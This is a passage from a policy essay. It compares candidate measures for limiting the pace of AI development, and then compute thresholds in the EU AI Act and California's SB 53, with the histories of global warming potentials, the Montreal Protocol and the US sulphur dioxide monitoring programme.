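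### Comparing the candidates

| | Pretraining loss | Division of computing power | AI's share of AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | Good for the first stage of training, blind to the rest | Moderate: it covers all research but misses gains in efficiency | Good on human control, poor on speed |
| Comparability | Good with a shared text and a correction for tokens | Fair, once companies agree on chip conversions and categories | Poor without a common definition of "leads" |
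| Ease of gaming | Easy for a company that wants to look weaker | Harder, though classification and outside computers leave gaps | Easy, by redrawing tasks or adding nominal approval |
| Who can check it | Anyone, for downloadable models; otherwise only people with inside access | Auditors with access to the company's logs | Evaluators who can see how staff work |

Computing power looks like the best basis for a first limit. Anthropic itself calls it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, and the chips exist whether or not a company reports them. Loss would be a useful second measure, especially if companies published it without a limit attached, because they would have less reason to distort it. The share of research that AI leads is better for informing the public than for limiting companies, at least until independent evaluators have applied the same definition in several places.

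All three depend on access to the leading companies. Ivanov could calculate the loss of downloadable models without asking permission, but nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can do that for their unreleased models. Even evaluators with inside access may be unable to publish their evidence, as METR found at Anthropic. Redactions would matter less for a limit than for a general assessment, because an evaluator could confirm that a company had stayed within the limit without publishing the details. Pachocki's proposal doesn't specify the evaluator.

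## Why do rough first measures stay in force, and what has replaced them?

If governments agree to limit the pace of AI development, they may keep their first measure for decades, long after its flaws are well known. Climate negotiators kept a formula that scientists published in 1990 partly to show how hard the problem was. Lawmakers have since written an equally rough measure of dangerous AI into law. Two older environmental regimes did better, one because its limits were easy to tighten and the other because it required good instruments.

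### From an illustration to a treaty

Carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide all warm the planet, but by different amounts per tonne and for different lengths of time. The *global warming potential* (GWP) converts a tonne of any gas into tonnes of carbon dioxide:

GWP = heat trapped by one tonne of the gas over H years ÷ heat trapped by one tonne of CO₂ over H years

The result for methane depends heavily on the time horizon, H. Methane lasts about 12 years in the air on average, so a tonne does about 80% of its heating within 20 years, and extending the horizon to 100 years multiplies its total heating by only about 1.25. Carbon dioxide lasts much longer, and its total heating over 100 years is about 3.7 times its total over 20. A tonne of methane therefore counts as about 81 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 20 years and about 28 over 100.

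The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, introduced the global warming potential (GWP) in its first report in 1990. The IPCC warned that no method for combining the relevant factors was universally accepted, and that it had used a simple approach to illustrate the difficulties. It gave figures for 20, 100 and 500 years, and presented these periods as candidates for discussion with no special significance.

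In 1997 governments needed a way to add up six kinds of greenhouse gas for the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding emission limits for developed countries. They adopted figures that compare the gases' warming effects over 100 years. This was the middle option, but no scientific finding favoured it over the alternatives.

The protocol asked governments to review the figures regularly and applied any revision only to later commitment periods. They did revise the figures, several years behind the science:

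| Regime | Methane counts as | IPCC report that supplied the figure | Latest IPCC figure when the period began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto, 2008–2012 | 21 | 1995 | 25 |
| Kyoto, 2013–2020 | 25 | 2007 | 25, then 28 later in 2013 |
| Paris Agreement, reports from 2024 | 28 | 2013 | 28 |

All three rows use a 100-year period. Under the Paris rules, which governments adopted in 2018, every country must use the 100-year GWP for its totals but may report other metrics as extra information.

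The choice of time horizon affects which projects are profitable. Suppose a landfill owner could capture 10,000 tonnes of methane a year and sell a credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent at $5. The project would earn $1.4 million a year at 28 credits per tonne of methane, and about $4 million at 81, the 20-year figure. If the equipment costs $2 million a year to own and run, the owner would build it only at 81 credits per tonne.

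### What the critics would use instead

Keith Shine, a climate physicist at the University of Reading, led the chapter of the 1990 report that introduced the GWP and later became one of its best-known critics. In *Alternatives to the Global Warming Potential for Comparing Climate Impacts*, Shine, Fuglestvedt and colleagues (2005) proposed the *global temperature-change potential*, which compares how much warmer a tonne of each gas leaves the world in a chosen year. Most of methane's warming has faded after 100 years, so at that point a tonne of methane counts as only about 4 tonnes of carbon dioxide by this metric.

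Shine (2009), in *The global warming potential*, called for an "interdisciplinary retrial" of the GWP. Other disciplines are needed because physics can show what each gas does in each year but not how much warming in 2040 matters compared with warming in 2120. Economists have their own candidate metrics, which Johansson (2009) compared with the physical ones in *Economics vs. Physical-based Metrics for Relative Greenhouse Gas Valuations*. An economic metric might, for example, value methane by what it costs to keep temperatures below a limit, so a tonne would count for more as the limit approached.

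A proposal from 2016 changed how people apply the GWP instead of replacing it. Carbon dioxide accumulates, so steady emissions keep raising the temperature. Steady methane emissions mostly replace methane that is breaking down, so they hold the temperature roughly where it is. The researchers therefore treated a lasting *change* in the rate of methane emissions as equivalent to a single release of carbon dioxide. A later version, called GWP*, multiplies the usual 100-year total by 4.53 for this year's methane and subtracts 4.25 times the total from 20 years earlier. For three hypothetical farms, the results are:

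| Farm | Methane 20 years ago (tonnes a year) | Methane now (tonnes a year) | Usual method (tonnes of CO₂) | GWP* (tonnes of CO₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long established | 100 | 100 | 2,800 | about 800 |
| New | 0 | 100 | 2,800 | about 12,700 |
| Shrinking | 100 | 70 | 1,960 | about −3,000 |

GWP* follows temperature much better than the usual method. But under GWP*, the shrinking farm appears to be removing carbon dioxide while it still emits 70 tonnes of methane a year, and the new farm pays about 16 times as much as an established neighbour with an identical herd. Switching to it would therefore benefit a country with large old herds, but not a poor country that wanted to start dairy farming. Using it to divide up responsibility is unfair unless governments also agree on who may emit what.

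The harshest critics reject using a single number to compare greenhouse gases. *The Global Warming Potential is Inconsistent with the Physics of Climate Change* calls the GWP "unphysical, unintuitive, arbitrary" and argues that carbon dioxide equivalents should not be used at all to describe what climate policies achieve. Governments could instead set a separate target for each gas, as New Zealand did in 2019 for methane from farming and waste.

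### Why the 100-year figure stayed

The GWP has stayed in force partly because the alternatives differ so widely. A government that wanted to replace 28 would have to choose among 4, 81 and formulas that depend on the past, and researchers had not agreed on a successor by the time Kyoto's first period ended. Shine and colleagues accepted that the GWP had kept some support because it was simple to design and apply.

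The IPCC also spent many years improving the formula it already had. Its 1995 report gave figures for about 40 gases and its 2001 report for about 90, and neither pursued an alternative, according to slides by Shine (UNFCCC, 2014). The 2007 report covered about 100 gases and discussed the temperature metric but gave no values for it. Governments therefore had long official tables for one metric and nothing comparable for the alternatives until 2013.

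There are also good reasons to keep a single stable unit. IPCC (2007) explained that a common metric lets countries and industries choose their own mix of cuts across gases within an overall limit. A steelworks can then pay a landfill to cut methane if that is cheaper than changing its furnaces. If the exchange rate between gases changed every few years, anyone who had invested based on the old rate could lose money, and totals from different years would not be comparable.

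The 100-year figure is also more useful than its name suggests. *New use of global warming potentials*, SMURPHS's summary of the 2016 study, reports that the figure effectively measures how much the gases warm the world 20 to 40 years after their release. For emissions today, that means roughly 2046 to 2066, when warming should be near its peak if governments meet their goals. The figure is therefore a reasonable guide for limiting peak warming, partly by luck. It is much worse for slowing warming in the next ten years and for comparing steady emissions with new ones.

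In most economic models, replacing the GWP with another metric changes the worldwide cost of meeting a temperature limit only slightly, although it could matter a great deal to countries with many cattle. This helps explain why the GWP has survived, because few governments would gain enough from a change to reopen an argument that all of them would have to settle together.

### Counting operations

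Lawmakers who wanted to regulate the most dangerous AI models had a harder problem because nobody could measure danger, so they used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts prepared for the state's governor, describes useful thresholds as compromises between what ought to attract scrutiny and what people can measure.

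Compute had advantages as a measure in 2023. The most capable models also took the most compute to train, and a developer can estimate the total before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that only a few companies could afford such training runs, once or twice a year each, so the rules would not affect anyone else. Supporters expected governments to raise the threshold over time.

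An American executive order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for reporting to the government. The threshold was meant to apply only until officials defined something better, but they had not done so when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California adopted the same figure that September.

The two main thresholds now in force do different legal jobs:

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
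|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Legal role | A presumption that the model has "high impact capabilities", which brings extra duties | Part of the definition of a "frontier model" |
| Exceptions | The developer can argue that its model is not so risky, and the Commission can designate a model below the line | None |
| Who can change it | The European Commission, without a new law | The state legislature |
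| Review | "When necessary" | Yearly recommendations, the first due by 1 January 2027 |

Article 51, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware among the reasons for changing the European figure. The duties that follow from that figure include evaluating the model, reducing serious risks and reporting incidents. Since August 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by restricting access to a model and fining its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

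In California, the count covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. Developers with a model above the threshold must publish certain information about it, but only those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before must publish a safety framework.

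### How the count drifts

The main weakness of a fixed compute threshold is that developers keep learning to do more with less. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* uses an estimate that training efficiency doubles every 16 months. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about sixfold a year, after placing scores from many tests on a single scale. The table takes a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today and shows how many would be enough for an equally capable one later:

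| Years from now | Doubling every 16 months | Sixfold every year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 × 10²⁵ | 10 × 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 0.28 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 0.05 × 10²⁵ |

At the faster rate, a new model below even the European threshold would, in about 15 months, match one that only just counts as "frontier" in California today. At the slower rate, this would take more than four years.

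Kaplan supplied evidence of this in December 2026. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new performance records. *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026), notes a later clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so it seems to cover the same stages as California's definition.

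This does not put Anthropic outside the California law. Kaplan said "most", and one model over the threshold is enough to make a company a frontier developer. Vladimir Nesov, another contributor to the thread, thought that the largest Claude models had probably crossed it. But the law requires reports on individual models only if they are frontier models, so a company could apparently release a record-setting model below the threshold without having to publish a report on it. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway, but other companies might not.

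The disclosure also showed how little outsiders know. Nesov had estimated that one family of Claude models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and now thinks the true figure may be a quarter of that. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that neither the EU nor the United States had an independent technical way to check what companies report. The count is also ambiguous, because chips can perform many quick, imprecise operations or fewer precise ones, and California's definition does not distinguish between them. A developer near the threshold could lower its total by choosing the more precise kind.

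Companies can also make models more capable without adding much to the compute count. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four techniques, among them fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and giving a model more computing time to answer a question. None of the regimes the paper compares attaches any duty to that last technique. Brundage and colleagues also use compute as an example of how a proxy can go wrong, because lawmakers first chose it when pretraining mattered most.

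### Has either threshold changed?

In the latest available accounts, the European figure is still 10²⁵ (*Beyond Training*, September 2026), and the Californian definition is still the one the legislature passed.

The EU has had both the power and the occasion to update its threshold for "systemic" AI models. The Commission was planning an update in July 2025, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies, and Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to a change, though it expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months. The EU did amend the AI Act that year, but the main effect was to postpone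 the rules for high-risk uses of AI. The European Parliament's guide *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) describes the amendment's purpose as fixing implementation problems such as missing technical standards.

The delay is easier to defend after Kaplan's statement. The European threshold covers too many models, but the obvious remedy, raising it to the American figure, would have removed the presumption from most of the year's Claude models, including some of the most capable models in the world. The Commission could still have designated them individually, but it would have had to justify each designation.

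In October 2026 the investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, objected to a draft federal bill with a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations. He attributed the draft to Anthropic and predicted that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) partly supports his objection, estimating that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028.

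Kumar and Manning also tested a relative threshold, which covers every model whose training run is within a factor of ten of the largest so far. It would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year. Legislators would not need to update it, but a company's model could fall below the threshold because a rival had trained a bigger one, and the threshold would still miss a small, efficient model that was as dangerous as a large one.

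California instead requires its Department of Technology to recommend changes every year. The department must consider whether developers can work out early if the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Those criteria favour compute over most alternatives, since a capability test would fail the first of them. However, the department can only advise. Other states have copied California's approach, according to the Carnegie report by Ziosi and others, and a new figure in California would not automatically change theirs.

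The governor's office has proposed going further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out recommendations from November for state-written baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing, and power to cap AI that builds its own successors. These are not yet law. If the legislature adopted them, less would depend on whether a model was above or below the 10²⁶ threshold.

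### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which Sabel and Victor took as their model, began with a modest target. Scientists had found the Antarctic ozone hole only two years earlier and were still working out its cause, so governments agreed to halve the main ozone-destroying chemicals (CFCs) by the end of the 1990s and planned to review the target later.

Two parts of the treaty made it easy to tighten. Article 6 required governments to reassess their controls at least every four years, starting in 1990, with advice from expert panels on the science, the effects and the available technology. Article 2 let them adjust the limits on any chemical already in the treaty without returning to national parliaments. If they could not reach consensus, a two-thirds majority could bind everybody, provided it included majorities of both the developed and the developing countries voting. An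 adjustment took effect about six months after formal notice.

Governments soon used the procedure to replace the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, a change they made in 1990. In 1992 they moved the date for developed countries forward to 1996. Adding a new chemical still required an amendment that each country had to ratify, so governments did not agree to phase down HFCs, the substitutes that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate, until 2016, and the phase-down took years more to spread.

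Governments were much better at revising the Montreal Protocol's limits than its metric. The protocol weights each chemical by its *ozone-depleting potential*, relative to a value of 1 for CFC-11, a common refrigerant and foam ingredient. A footnote describes the weights as estimates that governments would review and revise periodically, and they can do so through the protocol's quick adjustment procedure. But CFC-12 still has its original weight of 1.0, although later scientific assessments put it at about three quarters of that. The error did little harm because the weights no longer matter once the limit on every CFC is zero. The weights matter much more for HFCs, whose limits stop well short of zero and use 100-year global warming potentials from the IPCC's 2007 report.

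Governments also report their own production, and the treaty had no instrument of its own to check them. In 2018, scientists who sampled the air at remote stations showed that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about a quarter since 2012, though countries had reported almost no production since 2006. Using further measurements, scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 emissions were falling again. As with Volkswagen's diesels, people with no stake in the reported figure found the problem by measuring somewhere else.

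### Monitors in the chimneys

The American programme to reduce acid rain had the opposite strengths. In 1990 Congress ordered power companies to cut annual sulphur dioxide emissions by ten million tons from 1980 levels. Each plant needed one permit, called an allowance, for every ton it emitted, and companies could trade these permits.

Buyers and sellers of allowances both need to trust the emissions figures. Before the programme, regulators had relied largely on the sulphur content of the coal and occasional chimney tests. Congress required most of the plants in the programme to fit *continuous emission monitors*, which sample the gas in the chimney and record a figure for every hour. Companies send the records to the EPA, which checks and publishes them, and engineers regularly compare each monitor with a separate reference test. A company that emitted more than its allowances covered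 faced an automatic fine of $2,000 for each excess ton, adjusted for inflation, and had to make up the difference the following year.

The rules for missing data are especially clever. When a monitor fails, the company cannot report zero or choose its own estimate. The EPA's formula fills the gap, and it gets harsher as the monitor becomes less reliable. Suppose a plant usually emits 1 ton an hour and its monitor goes down for 100 hours:

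| Share of past hours with good data | Figure used for a long gap | Hypothetical rate (tons an hour) | Reported for the gap (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | A high reading (90th percentile) | 1.3 | 130 |
| 90% to 95% | A higher reading (95th percentile) | 1.5 | 150 |
| 80% to 90% | The highest recent reading | 2.0 | 200 |
| Under 80% | The most the plant could emit | 3.0 | 300 |

Since the plant emitted about 100 tons, it gives up between 30 and 200 extra allowances, so keeping the monitor running is cheaper. Nobody has to prove that the company broke the monitor on purpose.

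Arguments about measurement continued even with good instruments. Companies complained that the reference test overstated how fast gas moved up the chimney when it swirled, and in 1999 the EPA approved better methods, which lowered reported emissions at some plants. The change favoured the companies, but it corrected a physical error that either side could test.

Emissions from the plants fell from about 15.7 million tons in 1990 to about 5 million in 2010, and nearly every plant held enough allowances each year. Cheap low-sulphur coal and later rules also contributed to the drop in emissions. The monitors were expensive. By one estimate, they made up roughly 7% of the cost of complying in the early years.

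The programme's cap did not adapt to new evidence. Research in the 1990s showed that fine particles from sulphur dioxide were killing many more people than Congress had realised, which justified a much lower limit. But Congress had written the cap into the statute with no scheduled review. The EPA tried to tighten it through a regulation in 2005, a court found that rule unlawful in 2008, and a replacement took effect only in 2015. The parties to the ozone treaty could have made a comparable change at one meeting.

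### Four features, and what each costs

None of the five regimes has every feature that might let a weak measure give way to a better one:

| | Scheduled review | Independent measurer | Label marking it as temporary | Cautious default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-year GWP | Regular, but only of the values in practice | Scientists calculate the values | In the 1990 report, not in the treaties | No |
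| EU compute threshold | No fixed date | No | No | Yes, the presumption |
| California compute threshold | Yearly, advice only | No | No | No |
| Montreal Protocol | At least every four years | Yes, though outside the treaty | Yes, for the ozone weights | No |
| Sulphur dioxide programme | No | Yes | No | Yes, for missing data |

A scheduled review is the least demanding of the four approaches, and it worked best where the reviewers could also change the rule. Europe's open-ended power to revise its measure has produced no change so far, while the ozone treaty's scheduled reviews produced two large changes within five years. Reviews also create uncertainty for anyone who has to invest, and each one gives lobbyists another chance to loosen the rule. Kyoto sensibly limited the uncertainty by having governments announce new values in advance and apply them only to the next period, so nobody's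 past compliance changed. The same approach would badly delay revisions in AI, where a five-year period would span several generations of models.

Independent measurement did more than anything else to catch false figures, but it did not get bad formulas replaced. The IPCC has no stake in any country's emissions, yet it kept publishing more accurate values for a metric whose creators had doubted it. Someone also has to pay for independent measurement. A power company can tolerate a 7% surcharge, and the air-sampling stations that detected the CFC-11 emissions already existed for research. An AI developer would have to let outsiders read its chip logs, which raises concerns about trade secrets as well as cost.

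Labelling a measure as rough does little by itself. The Kyoto Protocol left out the IPCC's 1990 warnings, and the footnote on ozone weights still accompanies figures that nobody has revised. The United Nations dropped its labelled proxies within about two years, but agencies were already working on replacements. An expiry date would be stronger than a label. If the 10²⁶ figure lapsed after three years unless the legislature renewed it, lawmakers would have to reconsider it. But they might fail to agree and leave the state with no rule, and companies that opposed the law would have a strong reason to prolong the argument.

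A cautious default puts the burden on whoever can most easily supply the missing evidence, and it is the only one of the four that gives the measured party a reason to want better measurement. It works for sulphur dioxide because the penalty is proportionate. A plant with a broken monitor has to give up some extra allowances but is not forced to close. Europe's presumption is similar in spirit, since a developer that thinks its model is harmless can try to show it. A default that stopped a company from releasing its model would create the kind of pressure Karnofsky described at Anthropic. For AI, a closer equivalent to the sulphur dioxide rule would be to treat any model whose developer cannot document its training compute as over the threshold. This would require some record-keeping from an honest start-up and place a much heavier burden on a careless one.
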